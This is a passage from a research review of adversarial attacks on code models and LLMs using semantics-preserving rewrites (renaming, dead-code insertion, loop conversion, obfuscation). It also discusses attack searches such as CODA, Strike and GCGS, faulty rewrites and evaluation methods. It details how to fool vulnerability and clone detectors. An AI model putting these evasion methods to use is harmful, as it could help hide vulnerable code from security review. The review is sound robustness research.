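| Rename a parameter | 0.3 / 3.0 | 0.3 / 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 2.5 |
| Replace a Boolean constant | 0.0 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
| Unroll a `while` loop | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

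The three rewrites that insert new statements hurt seq2seq's performance the most. Loop unrolling, the only rewrite that doesn't involve choosing a word, barely affected either model. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the insertions work because their new tokens confuse the model.

Choosing the inserted word instead of picking it at random accounts for between about half and four fifths of the damage from the three rewrites that insert code. For try/catch on seq2seq, it raised the effect from 2.5 points to 9.4. The remaining damage is still larger than the effect of renaming a local variable or parameter at random. It could come from the changed structure, from fixed tokens such as `try` and `println`, or from the presence of any unfamiliar word.

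The table is less informative about rearranging code, because only some functions contain a `while` loop or a Boolean constant. A rewrite that changes few of the test programs can't lower the average F1 by much, even if it hurts performance on the programs it changes. A fairer measure would be the drop in F1 among programs where the rewrite can be applied.

Yefet and colleagues compared renaming with insertion more closely in 2019. They attacked code2vec either by renaming one variable or by declaring one unused variable, and searched for a name in the same way for both. The random attack had the same number of attempts. These are the success rates when any wrong prediction counted:

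| Change | Random names | Names chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Rename one variable | 65.9% | 94.0% |
| Declare one unused variable | 45.1% | 78.2% |

Renaming also worked better than adding an unused declaration when the attack had to produce a particular wrong name. Its success rate was higher for all ten target names, averaging 39% against 17%. Yefet and colleagues suggest that renaming is stronger because it changes every occurrence of a variable, whereas an unused declaration affects only a small part of the code.

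The test favoured renaming by leaving out methods that had no variables or parameters to rename. Only a structural rewrite could have worked on those methods, so including them would have given insertion some extra successes.

The same inserted name can also fool a model in more than one program. Adding `int introsorter = 0;` made code2vec predict `sort` with 100% probability for two methods it had previously named `reverseArray` and `indexOf`. Yefet and colleagues found few such cases, so a name usually has to be chosen for each program.

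Defences that target names also worked against insertion. After adversarial training, 31.2% of renaming attacks still succeeded against code2vec, but only 0.7% of attacks that inserted an unused variable did. Yefet and colleagues also trained a version that never sees variable names, and they list it as completely robust to both attacks. Hiding names doesn't quite guarantee robustness to insertion, because an extra declaration still adds paths to the syntax tree. But it prevents attackers from influencing the model through their choice of name, which was the main source of the attack's strength.

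### Rearranging code without dead code

Two ablations show how much an attacker can gain from structural rewrites without inserting dead code. In the first, from Strike's own results, the version without dead code still replaces control structures and reorders statements before it renames. It beat renaming alone by 4.0 points on CodeBERT, 8.2 on CodeGPT and 9.8 on CodeT5. These rewrites therefore seem to help even without dead code, though on CodeBERT they account for less than a third of the full gain.

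CODA provides a better test. It converts between `for` and `while` loops, changes the form of conditionals, switches between expressions such as `i++` and `i += 1`, and exchanges constants for variables. It adds no dead code, although the last kind of rewrite can introduce a new variable.

CODA uses examples from another class to decide what to change. It finds the label the model ranks second for the program under attack. From the training data, it draws 256 programs that the model correctly gives that label, and keeps the 64 that are most similar to the program under attack when names are ignored. If, for example, 80% of the loops in those programs are `while` loops, CODA converts each `for` loop to a `while` loop with a probability of 80%. It generates 64 versions in this way and keeps the one closest to the examples. Then it replaces names with names from the same examples, starting with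 the most similar pairs.

CodeBERT recognised one sorting function with 96.52% confidence. One of the examples was a palindrome checker that used `while` loops and the names `t` and `len`. CODA converted both `for` loops in the sorting function to `while` loops and changed `a` to `t` and `n` to `len`. CodeBERT then labelled the function a palindrome checker with 90.88% confidence. ALERT and CARROT had both failed to fool CodeBERT on this function. Tian and colleagues don't report the model's answer after the loop conversions alone, so the renaming may account for most of the change in its prediction.

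Their ablation covers all five tasks:

| Version of CODA | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 73.04% | 73.62% | 70.96% |
| Random structural rewrites, then renaming | 63.08% | 61.98% | 57.98% |
| Renaming only | 62.73% | 62.41% | 50.74% |
| Structural rewrites only | 35.14% | 26.24% | 38.21% |

In CODA's ablation, adding structural rewrites gained 10.3, 11.2 and 20.2 points over renaming alone. Extra queries can't explain these gains, because CODA picks its structural version without querying the target model. Inserted junk code can't explain them either. The ablation is therefore stronger evidence than Strike's that rearranging code exposes failures that the same renaming step misses. But a longer renaming search might have found some of those failures, and one of the five tasks uses a vulnerability detector as weak as the one in the Strike study.

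In CODA, structural rewrites alone fooled the models on 26% to 38% of programs, about as many as in Strike, although CODA tries only one finished version of each program. The two averages cover different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a well-chosen set of rewrites can replace many queries to the model when the attacker has suitable examples to copy.

Choosing structural rewrites at random before renaming raised the success rate by only 0.4 points on CodeBERT and lowered it by 0.4 on GraphCodeBERT, though it added 7.2 points on CodeT5. To help against the first two models, the rewrites had to make a program resemble code from the wrong class, not just change its structure. The author-imitation attack of 2019 succeeded in a similar way, by copying another programmer's preference for `while` loops.

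## Execution tests, static checks and human ratings of the rewritten programs

An attack succeeds only if the model was wrong to change its answer. When CODA's rewrites led CodeBERT to label a sorting function a palindrome checker, the new label counted as an error because the function was still supposed to sort. If the rewrites had stopped it from sorting, the original label would have been wrong too.

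A rewrite can preserve a program's ordinary behaviour but change its correct label. One of Quiring and colleagues' rewrites replaces a variable-length C++ string with an array of 1,000 characters, and they note that the two aren't strictly equivalent. With short inputs the output stays the same, and the author's name is still the right label. But under C++ standards before 2020, a longer input would overflow the array. The rewrite could therefore make a safe program vulnerable, and a vulnerability detector that changed its answer would be right.

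A rewrite can change a program's behaviour and still leave its label correct. Asgari and colleagues give the example of type inference, where a model predicts a variable's type. Replacing one integer with another changes what the program computes, but the variable is still an integer. They also warn that names are crucial evidence for tasks such as method-name prediction, so renaming can make the right answer harder to find even when the program's behaviour stays the same.

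No procedure can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. For any program P, we can write one function that runs P and then returns 0, and another that returns 0 immediately. The two functions are equivalent exactly when P eventually stops. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. It is still possible to prove that a particular rewrite is safe under stated conditions, though the practical difficulty is getting those conditions right.

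### Where ordinary rewrites go wrong

The usual rule for turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop moves the update step to the end of the body. Asgari and colleagues' review gives the rule in this form, and so do Zhang and colleagues in their formal definition. It fails if the body contains `continue`, which jumps straight to the next round of the loop. Suppose `passMargin` ignored negative scores:

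```java
    for (int i = 0; i < scores.length; i++) {
        if (scores[i] < 0) continue;
        if (scores[i] >= limit) passed++;
        else failed++;
    }
```

In a `for` loop, `i++` still runs after `continue`. The rule turns the loop into this:

```java
    int i = 0;
    while (i < scores.length) {
        if (scores[i] < 0) continue;
        if (scores[i] >= limit) passed++;
        else failed++;
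        i++;
    }
```

Now `continue` skips `i++`, so the program keeps checking the first negative score forever. A correct converter would put a copy of `i++` before every `continue` that belongs to the loop, or leave such loops unchanged.

Reordering fails when two statements share state that their text doesn't show:

```java
    int first = input.nextInt();
    int second = input.nextInt();
```

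If two statements each read the next number from the same input into a different variable, swapping them gives each variable the other's value, even though neither statement uses the variable that the other sets. Random number generators, open files and global variables can cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues reorder only statements without data or control dependencies, but their tool works on syntax alone and doesn't analyse which functions call which, so it has no information about what a called function changes.

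Zhang and colleagues write that all fifteen of their rewrites are guaranteed to preserve behaviour, but several do so only under conditions missing from the published rules. One rewrite deletes comments and statements that print debugging hints. Deleting a print statement changes the output, and the formal rule is broader than the description because it covers any `printf` call with constant arguments. If a contest program prints its answer with `printf("YES")`, the rule would remove that answer from the output.

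Another rewrite turns a `do` loop into a `while` loop by placing a copy of the body in front. Any `break` that belonged to the original loop is now outside it in the copy, where it is either an error or exits a different loop. A third turns a `switch` statement into `if` and `else` branches. In C, a case without a `break` runs on into the next case, but an `if` branch doesn't.

The actual tool may handle these cases better than the published rules do. But Zhang and colleagues report no test runs of the rewritten programs, so it is unknown how many of the 52,000 programs that each strategy produced are broken. CloneGen would count a detector's answer as an error even if the rewrite had changed what the program does.

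### Audits of published rewrites

The broadest recent audit suggests that such faults are common. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 different rewrites in 28 publications. They tested 39 of them, using public code from four of the publications, including Quiring and colleagues' 2019 study. They applied each rewrite to C and C++ functions from Devign, a collection drawn from open-source projects, and read up to 20 of the results. For 23 of the 39, they found at least one function whose behaviour had changed.

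A single faulty result was enough to reject a rewrite, so this doesn't mean that 59% of the programs in published attacks are broken. The original studies also used different data. For example, some Devign functions contain assembly code, which one tool's renaming didn't account for. In another case, a rewrite moved the declaration of `i` into the first of two loops, so `i` was undeclared in the second.

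Passing the audit isn't strong evidence that a rewrite is safe, because a rewrite that breaks 5% of programs has a 36% chance of producing 20 correct results in a row. Hort and colleagues acknowledge that more extensive checks might find further faults, and recommend a shared library of rewrites proven correct.

The 16 rewrites in which the audit found no fault changed the predictions of two vulnerability detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, in 49% of cases. But both detectors were right less than 65% of the time before the rewrites, and the 49% includes wrong answers that became right. The audit also provides little evidence about rearranging code, because only four rewrites applied to every function, and those changed whitespace, comments or dead code. Some of the others applied to just three functions.

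*NatGVD* (2025) reports a better result for its own rewrites on the same collection. Every rewritten file compiled, and two of its authors compared 100 files with the originals and judged them all equivalent. If the sample was random and they missed nothing, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the files were broken. However, they were checking their own attack, and compiling a file wouldn't reveal the fault with `continue`.

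Even renaming can stop a program from compiling. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), 1,303 of 1,434 C functions (90.9%) still compiled after a renaming attack. The other 131 did not compile because of clashes with names from standard header files, such as `size_t` and `malloc`. The study counts these as failed attacks, so they don't inflate its success rate.

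### How errors build up along a chain

If each rewrite independently has probability p of breaking the program, a chain of k rewrites leaves it intact with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Even a small fault rate per rewrite can therefore become substantial over a chain of ten.

Duan and colleagues checked the programs produced by Strike, their 2026 attack, with static checks, which examine code without running it. They used a separate set of checks for each kind of rewrite.

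- For dead code, the original statements must be unchanged, and the new ones can't assign to existing variables, call functions or jump elsewhere.
- For control structures, the check compares conditions, bodies, side effects, loop updates and jumps such as `continue`.
- For reordering, the statements must be the same, and those with an apparent dependency must stay in order.
- For renaming, every occurrence must change consistently, without clashing with another name.

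| Rewrite | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-code insertion | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Control-structure replacement | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |
| Statement reordering | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Renaming | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |

If steps pass or fail independently, the probability that a chain with one step of each kind passes every check is 0.9872 × 0.9264 × 0.9791 × 0.9958 = 0.892, or about 89%. A program is unverified when the check couldn't establish that its behaviour was preserved, so it may still be correct. Excluding only definite failures would leave about 96% of chains. Most of the difference comes from control structures, which are hard to compare automatically.

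Problems at different steps are probably not independent, because an unusual program may cause trouble for several rewrites at once. But if the rates hold for programs that go through all four steps, this dependence can't change the result much. Between 88.9% and 92.6% of programs would pass every check. The low end assumes that no program has trouble with more than one step, and the high end assumes that the problems fall on the same programs as much as possible. Between 96.4% and 98.2% would have no definite failure.

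Longer chains could have much lower pass rates. If the figures for control structures applied to each replacement separately, only 47% of chains with ten replacements would pass every check, and 83% would avoid a definite failure. This is only an illustration, since Duan and colleagues don't report how the rates change with the number of rewrites.

Duan and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the rewritten program passes every check that applies to it, so failed and unverified programs lower Strike's attack success rate. On vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, Strike succeeded 98.9% of the time, so nearly all of its finished programs must have passed. Most of those attacks therefore probably ended before using all four kinds of rewrite.

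The checks can also miss faults. Suppose Strike inserted `int probe = scores[0];` at the start of `passMargin`. The line doesn't assign to an existing variable, call a function or contain a jump, so it meets the stated conditions. But it crashes the program when the array is empty, whereas the original returns 0. Swapping the two `nextInt` calls could also pass the reordering check.

Two rewrites that are each safe on their own can also break a program when combined. Suppose the loop in `passMargin` skips negative scores by wrapping the rest of its body in `if (scores[i] >= 0) { … }`. One rewrite could replace this block with `if (scores[i] < 0) continue;`, which is safe in a `for` loop. Loop conversion is also safe on the original program, but applying it after the first rewrite creates the endless loop described above. Testing each rewrite only on the original program would miss this fault,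 so a study of chains has to compare the final program with the original.

### Running the rewritten programs

In 2019, Quiring and colleagues checked every program their tree search had rewritten, using the test input that their source programming contest supplies for each problem. The output was the same before and after rewriting in every case. This test covers the whole chain of rewrites, whatever its length.

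This doesn't contradict the 2025 audit, which applied the rewrites to different code. A rewrite can be safe on short contest programs and fail on functions from large projects. A test can also show only that two programs agree on the inputs it uses. Each of the following faults compiles, and a test would miss it without a suitable input:

| Faulty rewrite | Input that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Converting a loop that contains `continue` | A list with a negative score |
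| Swapping two `nextInt` calls | Two different numbers |
| Inserting `int probe = scores[0];` | An empty list |
| Replacing a string with a fixed array | 1,000 or more characters |

Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't guarantee equivalence. Some of the library functions they exchange behave differently in rare situations, such as when memory runs out.

Duan and colleagues ran Strike's rewritten programs for one of their three tasks, vulnerability detection. They put each rewritten function back into its complete source file from Juliet without changing anything else. They then compiled and ran the original and rewritten versions under the same conditions, with tools that detect memory errors and other faults. A vulnerable function had to produce the same category of failure as before, and a safe one had to finish normally with the same output.

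| Target model | Programs validated | Same runtime verdict | Attack success | Success with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 88.29% | 98.61% | 98.82% | 97.57% |
| CodeGPT | 88.16% | 98.78% | 98.71% | 97.62% |
| CodeT5 | 87.80% | 98.39% | 97.83% | 96.35% |

The last three columns cover only the validated programs. Requiring the same verdict lowered the success rate by 1.1 to 1.5 points, so broken programs explain very little of Strike's success on this task. The search also did not appear to favour broken programs. With CodeBERT as the target, they made up about 1.3% of the successes and 1.4% of all validated programs.

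These figures exclude about 12% of the programs because Duan and colleagues couldn't match them to a source file, compile them, run them or get a reliable verdict. This could hide some failures, since a program that no longer compiled after a rewrite would be excluded instead of counted against the attack. But even if every missing program were broken, the attack would still have succeeded on 85% to 86% of all eligible programs.

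A vulnerable function can fail in a different place after rewriting and still keep its category of failure, so the same verdict doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. The test also depends on having the functions' complete source files, so the uncertainty about whether the functions came from Juliet casts doubt on the results.

Duan and colleagues didn't run execution tests for clone detection and code summarisation because the datasets contain code fragments that can't run on their own. They rely instead on the static checks, human ratings and a similarity score, and they state that this evidence doesn't establish equivalence. The score compares a language model's numerical representations of the original and rewritten programs, and it averaged about 97% on both tasks. Changing `<` to `<=` can change a program's result but might barely alter its representation.

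### Human ratings

A program can behave correctly and still look odd to a reader. Quiring and colleagues asked 15 people (four undergraduates, six graduate students and five professionals) to spot rewritten programs. Each person received nine solutions to the same contest problem, all by different authors. Three were unmodified examples. Participants were told that three of the other six had been rewritten, and had to identify which.

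The participants classified 60% of the programs correctly, against 50% expected by chance. The professionals also scored 60%, while the undergraduates scored highest, at 66.7%. Some participants mistook unused type names and inconsistent operators in the original programs for signs of rewriting. Because there were so few participants, the 95% confidence interval, based on the spread of their scores, is wide, at about 48% to 72%. The rewrites may therefore have been anywhere from undetectable to fairly noticeable.

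Duan and colleagues asked twelve people outside the research team to rate 330 pairs of original and rewritten code. Each rater had at least a master's degree and more than five years of programming experience. The pairs came from five attacks, with 90 from Strike. Raters scored from 1 to 5 how natural the changes looked and how similar the two versions were. Strike's naturalness scores were mostly near the top of the scale, while CODA scored lower on both measures.

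The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.679, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Values between 0.667 and 0.8 are commonly considered good enough only for tentative conclusions. The raters also knew which version was the original, so their scores don't show whether someone who saw only the rewritten program would notice anything strange.

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) collected human judgements of rewrites applied to buggy Java programs. The raters found 58.8% of all the rewrites natural and 19.3% unnatural, and disagreed about the rest. Structural rewrites of whole statements did much worse, with 27.4% rated natural and 62.4% unnatural. The study attributes this to the complicated changes needed to alter a program's structure while keeping its behaviour.

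None of these three studies measured how plausibility changes as chains get longer. Quiring and colleagues and Duan and colleagues showed people finished programs without grouping them by number of rewrites, and the 2024 study rated rewrites individually. The closest evidence comes from Applis's experiments, where perplexity rose after ten random rewrites of Python code, but perplexity is calculated by a statistical model, not judged by human readers. Researchers could measure the effect directly by showing people the same program after one, three, five and ten rewrites, without telling them which version was which. In their 2025 review, Asgari and colleagues list the naturalness of rewritten code and the share that compiles among the subjects that still need study.

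## Tests on large language models

A clone detector returns a label and a score, and most of the searches described so far lower that score step by step. A large language model that writes code or prose returns only a string of tokens, so an attacker has no score for the correct answer to track. Many different outputs can also be correct.

Some interfaces return the probability of each token the model wrote, and a search can use these probabilities as a guide because they show how confident the model was in its answer. If a reference answer exists, the search can also measure how much the model's output overlaps with it, as Duan and colleagues do for summaries. Without token probabilities or a reference answer, the only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded.

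Judging success also takes more work. Researchers can run tests on a program the model writes, but the output may vary between requests. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) therefore prompts each model ten times for every bug, original or rewritten. A prompt succeeds if at least one of the proposed repairs passes all the tests. At ten prompts per candidate, a greedy search for a chain of five rewrites among 45 sites would need up to 2,150 prompts for one program, compared with 215 queries for a classifier.

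Tests on language models follow two designs. A fixed design applies chosen or randomly drawn rewrites to every program, regardless of the model's replies, and measures how often the model errs on a typical rewritten program. An adaptive search uses the replies to choose the next rewrite and measures whether it can find any error. The two designs can give very different results for the same model. If a model errs on 2% of the rewritten versions of every program, a fixed test records 98% accuracy, but a search that tries 200 random versions of each program finds an error for 98% of the programs.

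### Greedy Cayley Graph Search

In 2025, Štorek and colleagues built Greedy Cayley Graph Search (GCGS), an adaptive search for chains of rewrites that fool code-writing models. A Cayley graph maps everything that can be reached with a fixed set of basic moves, called generators. In GCGS, the generators are basic rewrites and their reverses. Each point on the graph is a chain of rewrites, and each edge adds one rewrite, starting from the empty chain. The graph is an infinite tree because it treats two chains as different even when they produce the same program.

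This picture suits renaming better than structural rewrites. Changing `passed` to `n1` can be reversed exactly, but a `for` loop converted to `while` and back can end up with its start and step outside the header. Any generator can also follow any other on the map, but loop conversion needs a loop to convert, so the implementation has to check that each step is valid.

For a model that writes code, GCGS measures confidence as the average log probability of the output tokens:

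α(c) = (1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where c is the input code and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens the model wrote. If it wrote three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, α is −0.34. This is an indirect guide, because the model may become less confident while still writing a correct program, or write a wrong one confidently.

The search assumes that two rewrites which each lower confidence will lower it at least as far together as the better of them does alone:

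α(g₁g₂(c)) ≤ min(α(g₁(c)), α(g₂(c))).

Štorek and colleagues tested this on open models with two sets of programming problems and found strong statistical support, with p-values below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. But their test measured the average over many pairs, so it doesn't show how many individual pairs break the rule.

GCGS works in rounds:

1. It draws a random set of basic rewrites and tests each one alone, stopping if any succeeds.
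2. It ranks the rewrites by the confidence they left, lowest first.
3. It applies them in that order, querying the model after each addition and skipping any that conflict with the chain so far.
4. If the whole chain fails, it draws a new set, keeps the earlier measurements and starts again, until it reaches the query limit.

Suppose the model's confidence is −0.10 before any change, and the search draws five renamings for `passMargin`. The scores are invented.

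| Renaming | Confidence when applied alone |
|---|---|
| `passed` to `n1` | −0.19 |
| `passed` to `buffer` | −0.16 |
| `limit` to `key` | −0.15 |
| `failed` to `total` | −0.12 |
| `scores` to `items` | −0.09 |

The ranked form of greedy search first tests the five renamings separately, which takes five queries. It then starts a chain with `n1`, skips `buffer` because `passed` already has a new name, and tries adding `key`, `total` and `items`, using one query each. The round therefore takes at most eight queries and builds a chain of up to four renamings.

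### What chains added to single renamings

The models wrote Python functions from descriptions. Each prompt contained three solved problems from the same collection, and the attack changed names in those examples. An attack succeeded if the model's function passed every test before the change but failed at least one afterwards.

The control tested basic rewrites only one at a time. The table shows results for five of the eight models on 164 problems from HumanEval+ and 378 from MBPP+, two standard sets of short programming exercises.

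| Model | Search | HumanEval+ success | Queries | MBPP+ success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Single renamings | 92.0% | 145 | 98.4% | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | GCGS | 81.8% | 150 | 40.7% | 233 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single renamings | 93.7% | 90 | 99.9% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GCGS | 97.1% | 65 | 99.9% | 22 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | Single renamings | 76.9% | 283 | 95.3% | 84 |
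| DeepSeek Coder 33B | GCGS | 85.7% | 240 | 96.4% | 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Single renamings | 43.5% | 501 | 73.2% | 228 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | GCGS | 50.6% | 492 | 75.4% | 235 |

Štorek and colleagues used only renaming in every experiment because names offer far more options than changes to control flow. They acknowledge that other rewrites may give different results. The success rates therefore show that names can mislead large language models, but they are not evidence about structural rewrites.

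Chaining renamings also helped little. Across the six open models, GCGS beat single renamings by an average of 5.2 points on HumanEval+ and 1.2 points on MBPP+. Its successful attacks on those models changed an average of only 1.8 to 2.6 names on HumanEval+ and 1.1 to 1.6 on MBPP+. One well-chosen name was usually enough, so the experiment can't show how well the search would find an error that needs five rewrites at once.

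Claude's interface didn't return token probabilities, so Štorek and colleagues attacked it only with single renamings. They set every model to choose its most likely token each time, but Claude's answers can vary slightly even then. They queried Claude 75 to 145 times per problem, so some of its failures may have come from the repeated queries rather than the new names.

This problem is worse when a model samples its answers at random. At a higher sampling temperature, which makes the output more varied, GCGS succeeded against Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on 99.6% of HumanEval+ problems, up from 50.6%, with an average of 70 queries. But a model with a 5% chance of error on an unchanged prompt would fail at least once in 70 attempts 97% of the time. To separate the effect of the rewrites from random error, researchers would have to send the original prompt the same number of times.

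The search takes many more queries when success is defined more narrowly. When an attack counted as successful only if the model's code passed its functional tests but failed a security test, attacks succeeded 52% of the time on average and took roughly 2,900 to 5,900 queries.

GCGS had a larger advantage on small classifiers, where it could use the correct label's score to guide its search. In clone detection with CodeBERT, it succeeded on 72.3% of programs with 1,032 queries, while RNNS, another renaming attack, succeeded on 42.9% with 1,036. The nearly equal query counts make this a better comparison than most, but different candidate names could still explain part of the gap.

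A version that learned useful renamings in advance reached 81.0% with 728 queries per program. Learning them took about 1.18 million queries and saved 304 queries per program, so it would reduce the total number of queries only after about 3,900 programs.

### Structural searches on newer models

Duan and colleagues also tested Strike on two newer models, StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Both are designed like large language models but have only about 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their task was to label functions as vulnerable or safe, so the attack could still use a class score to guide its search.

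On Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, Strike succeeded 99.96% of the time with an average of 806 queries, compared with 96.18% and 1,549 queries for CODA. Strike also had the higher success rate on StarCoderBase-1B. But the Qwen classifier was only 61.86% accurate before the attack. If the test set was the same 2,732 functions as in the main experiment, the classifier labelled about 1,690 correctly, and Strike failed on an average of fewer than one of those per run, while CODA failed on about 65. Because the classifier was so weak, a success rate near 100% is little evidence of how robust newer models are. Duan and colleagues didn't repeat their ablation on these two models, so it is unknown how much the structural rewrites contributed to these results.

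The beam search in *Auto-SPT* gives better evidence on structural rewrites. It was tested on models including EmbeddingGemma and Snowflake's Arctic Embed, recent models that turn text into lists of numbers for comparison. The search ran for ten steps, using one of two sets of 20 rewrites. The first set had five implementations each of renaming, loop conversion and two changes to conditionals. The second had 20 new kinds of rewrite designed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, such as reorganising a program around a state machine or flattening its arrays.

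The table shows the average distance between the original program and the worst version the search found, where 0 means the detector treats them as clones and 1 means it doesn't.

| Target model | Familiar rewrites | New rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.533 | 0.947 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.147 | 0.721 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.390 | 0.803 |
| Arctic Embed | 0.194 | 0.929 |

The search procedure and the number of options were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the rewrites. The familiar set included renaming but was still much less effective. This suggests that unusual structural rewrites can expose failures that ordinary renaming and loop conversion miss, even in recent models. However, the new set also mixes inserted and rearranged code, and its names weren't chosen as carefully to mislead the model as those in a dedicated renaming attack. For every model except CodeBERT,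 the researchers trained only the final layer on clone detection, which may have made those models easier to fool.

### Four obfuscations, one at a time

Fixed tests take less computation because they involve no search. Feng and Saha (2025), in *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, applied four obfuscations separately to 170 C programs, making 680 rewritten versions. Arithmetic encoding replaces an expression such as `a + 1` with `(a * 4 + 4) / 4`. Branch encoding hides a condition behind operations on bits. The other two are control-flow flattening and the insertion of opaque predicates, conditions that always have the same result but look as if they might not, so they can guard a branch that never runs.

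The models had to restore the original program. Unlike in labelling or summarising tasks, the instructions told them that the code was obfuscated. Feng and Saha compared the behaviour of the restored and original programs using KLEE, a tool that explores the possible paths through a program and generates test inputs for them. A restored program scored close to 100 if KLEE generated about as many tests for it as for the original.

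| Obfuscation | GPT-4.1-mini | Codestral | Ministral 8B | GPT-4.1-mini, trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic encoding | 47.1 | 54.6 | 4.0 | 86.1 |
| Branch encoding | 39.9 | 44.8 | 25.5 | 76.8 |
| Control-flow flattening | 39.1 | 52.8 | 22.4 | 71.8 |
| Opaque predicates | 52.3 | 46.3 | 30.8 | 61.7 |

Feng and Saha conclude that opaque predicates are consistently the hardest. That holds for GPT-4.1-mini after training, but before training it scored highest on them, and so did Ministral. Each score comes from about 33 programs, and results vary widely between programs, so the standard error for the untrained GPT-4.1-mini is about 8 points. Chance could therefore explain much of the ranking.

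The score is also a poor test of equivalence. A function that returns `x + 1` and one that returns `x - 1` each have a single path, so a wrong restoration can get a full score. Compilation is even weaker evidence of equivalence. When the untrained GPT-4.1-mini restored programs, between 88% and 94% of them compiled, but its behaviour scores were only 39 to 52.

### Stacking up to six obfuscations

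*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) varies the number of obfuscations applied to C and C++ programs. It compiles the programs and uses a decompiler to turn the machine code back into pseudocode. The level, from 1 to 6, is the number of obfuscations applied out of a set of six, and all 63 combinations are included. The build process largely fixes the order in which obfuscations are applied, because some act on the source code, some during compilation and some on the finished program.

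At Level 6, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9% for preserving the program's meaning. ChatDEOB, a smaller model trained to undo obfuscation, scored 58.3%, and ReCopilot, trained on other kinds of binary analysis, scored 54.6%. When the code had only one obfuscation, DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.4% on bogus control flow and 81.6% on instruction substitution.

These figures measure how similar the restored program is to the original, not accuracy. Decompiled pseudocode can't run, so the score combines a language model's comparison of the two programs with the overlap in their inputs, global variables, function calls and return values. Before any model tried to restore it, the obfuscated code scored 71.0% on bogus control flow and 86.2% on instruction substitution, so DeepSeek-R1 lowered the score in both cases. A low score at Level 6 may be partly because six obfuscations leave the code further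 from the original, rather than because the model understands it less well.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports accuracy on code comprehension at several tiers of obfuscation. The tiers are ordered by how heavily the code is obfuscated, not by the number of rewrites, and L0 is the original code.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L1b | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 12.4% | 13.2% | 9.6% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
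| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.4% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% | 16.8% | 19.8% |

Every model did at least slightly better at L1 than on the original code, and none declined steadily. Three were wrong most of the time even without obfuscation, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The reasoning model's results are more informative, as its accuracy fell 12 points between L0 and L1b, then partly recovered at the heavier tiers. The kind of obfuscation seems to have mattered more than how heavy it was.

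### Longer chains on StarCoder

*CodeMorph* uses longer chains. GPT-4 first renames functions and variables, then attempts up to 15 more rewrites of the program. *CodeMorph* keeps a new version only if it is no more similar to the original than the previous version was. The search doesn't use the target model's replies, so that model receives only the finished program.

The target was StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model that had to fill in one, three or five missing lines. Human judges decided whether its code behaved the same as the original. Accuracy fell by an average of 24.67 percentage points, equivalent to 74 of 300 tasks, and by 45 points when one line of Python was missing.

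Accuracy was 94.3% after single rewrites, which suggests that chains can lower it much more, but the two tests used different programs. The single-rewrite test covered only two, while the main test covered 100 in five languages. Every chain also included renaming. StarCoder was trained on the original programs, so accuracy may have dropped partly because it could no longer recall them. *CodeMorph* doesn't report accuracy after each rewrite in a chain, so it's unclear where the drop occurred.

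The paper compares its method of choosing rewrites with random selection. On Python and Go, its finished programs lowered accuracy by 15 points more on average than randomly rewritten ones. The method gives each of six categories of rewrite a probability proportional to e^(g/2), where g is how much that category last reduced similarity to the original program. If g is 0.3 for one category and zero for the others, that category's probability is 18.9%, compared with 16.7% if all six were equally likely. The selection is therefore close to random, and the rule that rejects versions more similar to the original may explain more of the advantage than the selection does.

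Each rewrite costs about $0.20, so 15 attempts cost about $3 per program before the target model receives a single query.

### How current the tested models are

Most of these tests used models that have since been replaced. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini date from April 2025, and the tested version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. Even the 2026 study of stacked obfuscations used GPT-4o, o1 and a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. But Tian and colleagues tested current coding agents in 2026 and found that the agents missed more vulnerabilities when JavaScript programs were rewritten.

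No published search seems to have tested chains of loop conversions, reorderings and similar rewrites against the leading models of late 2026, although very recent work is easy to miss. Success rates from older models may not carry over to these models. GCGS succeeded on 76.0% of HumanEval+ problems against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 Coder, with 299 queries per problem, but on only 50.6% against the 32-billion version, with 492 queries per problem.
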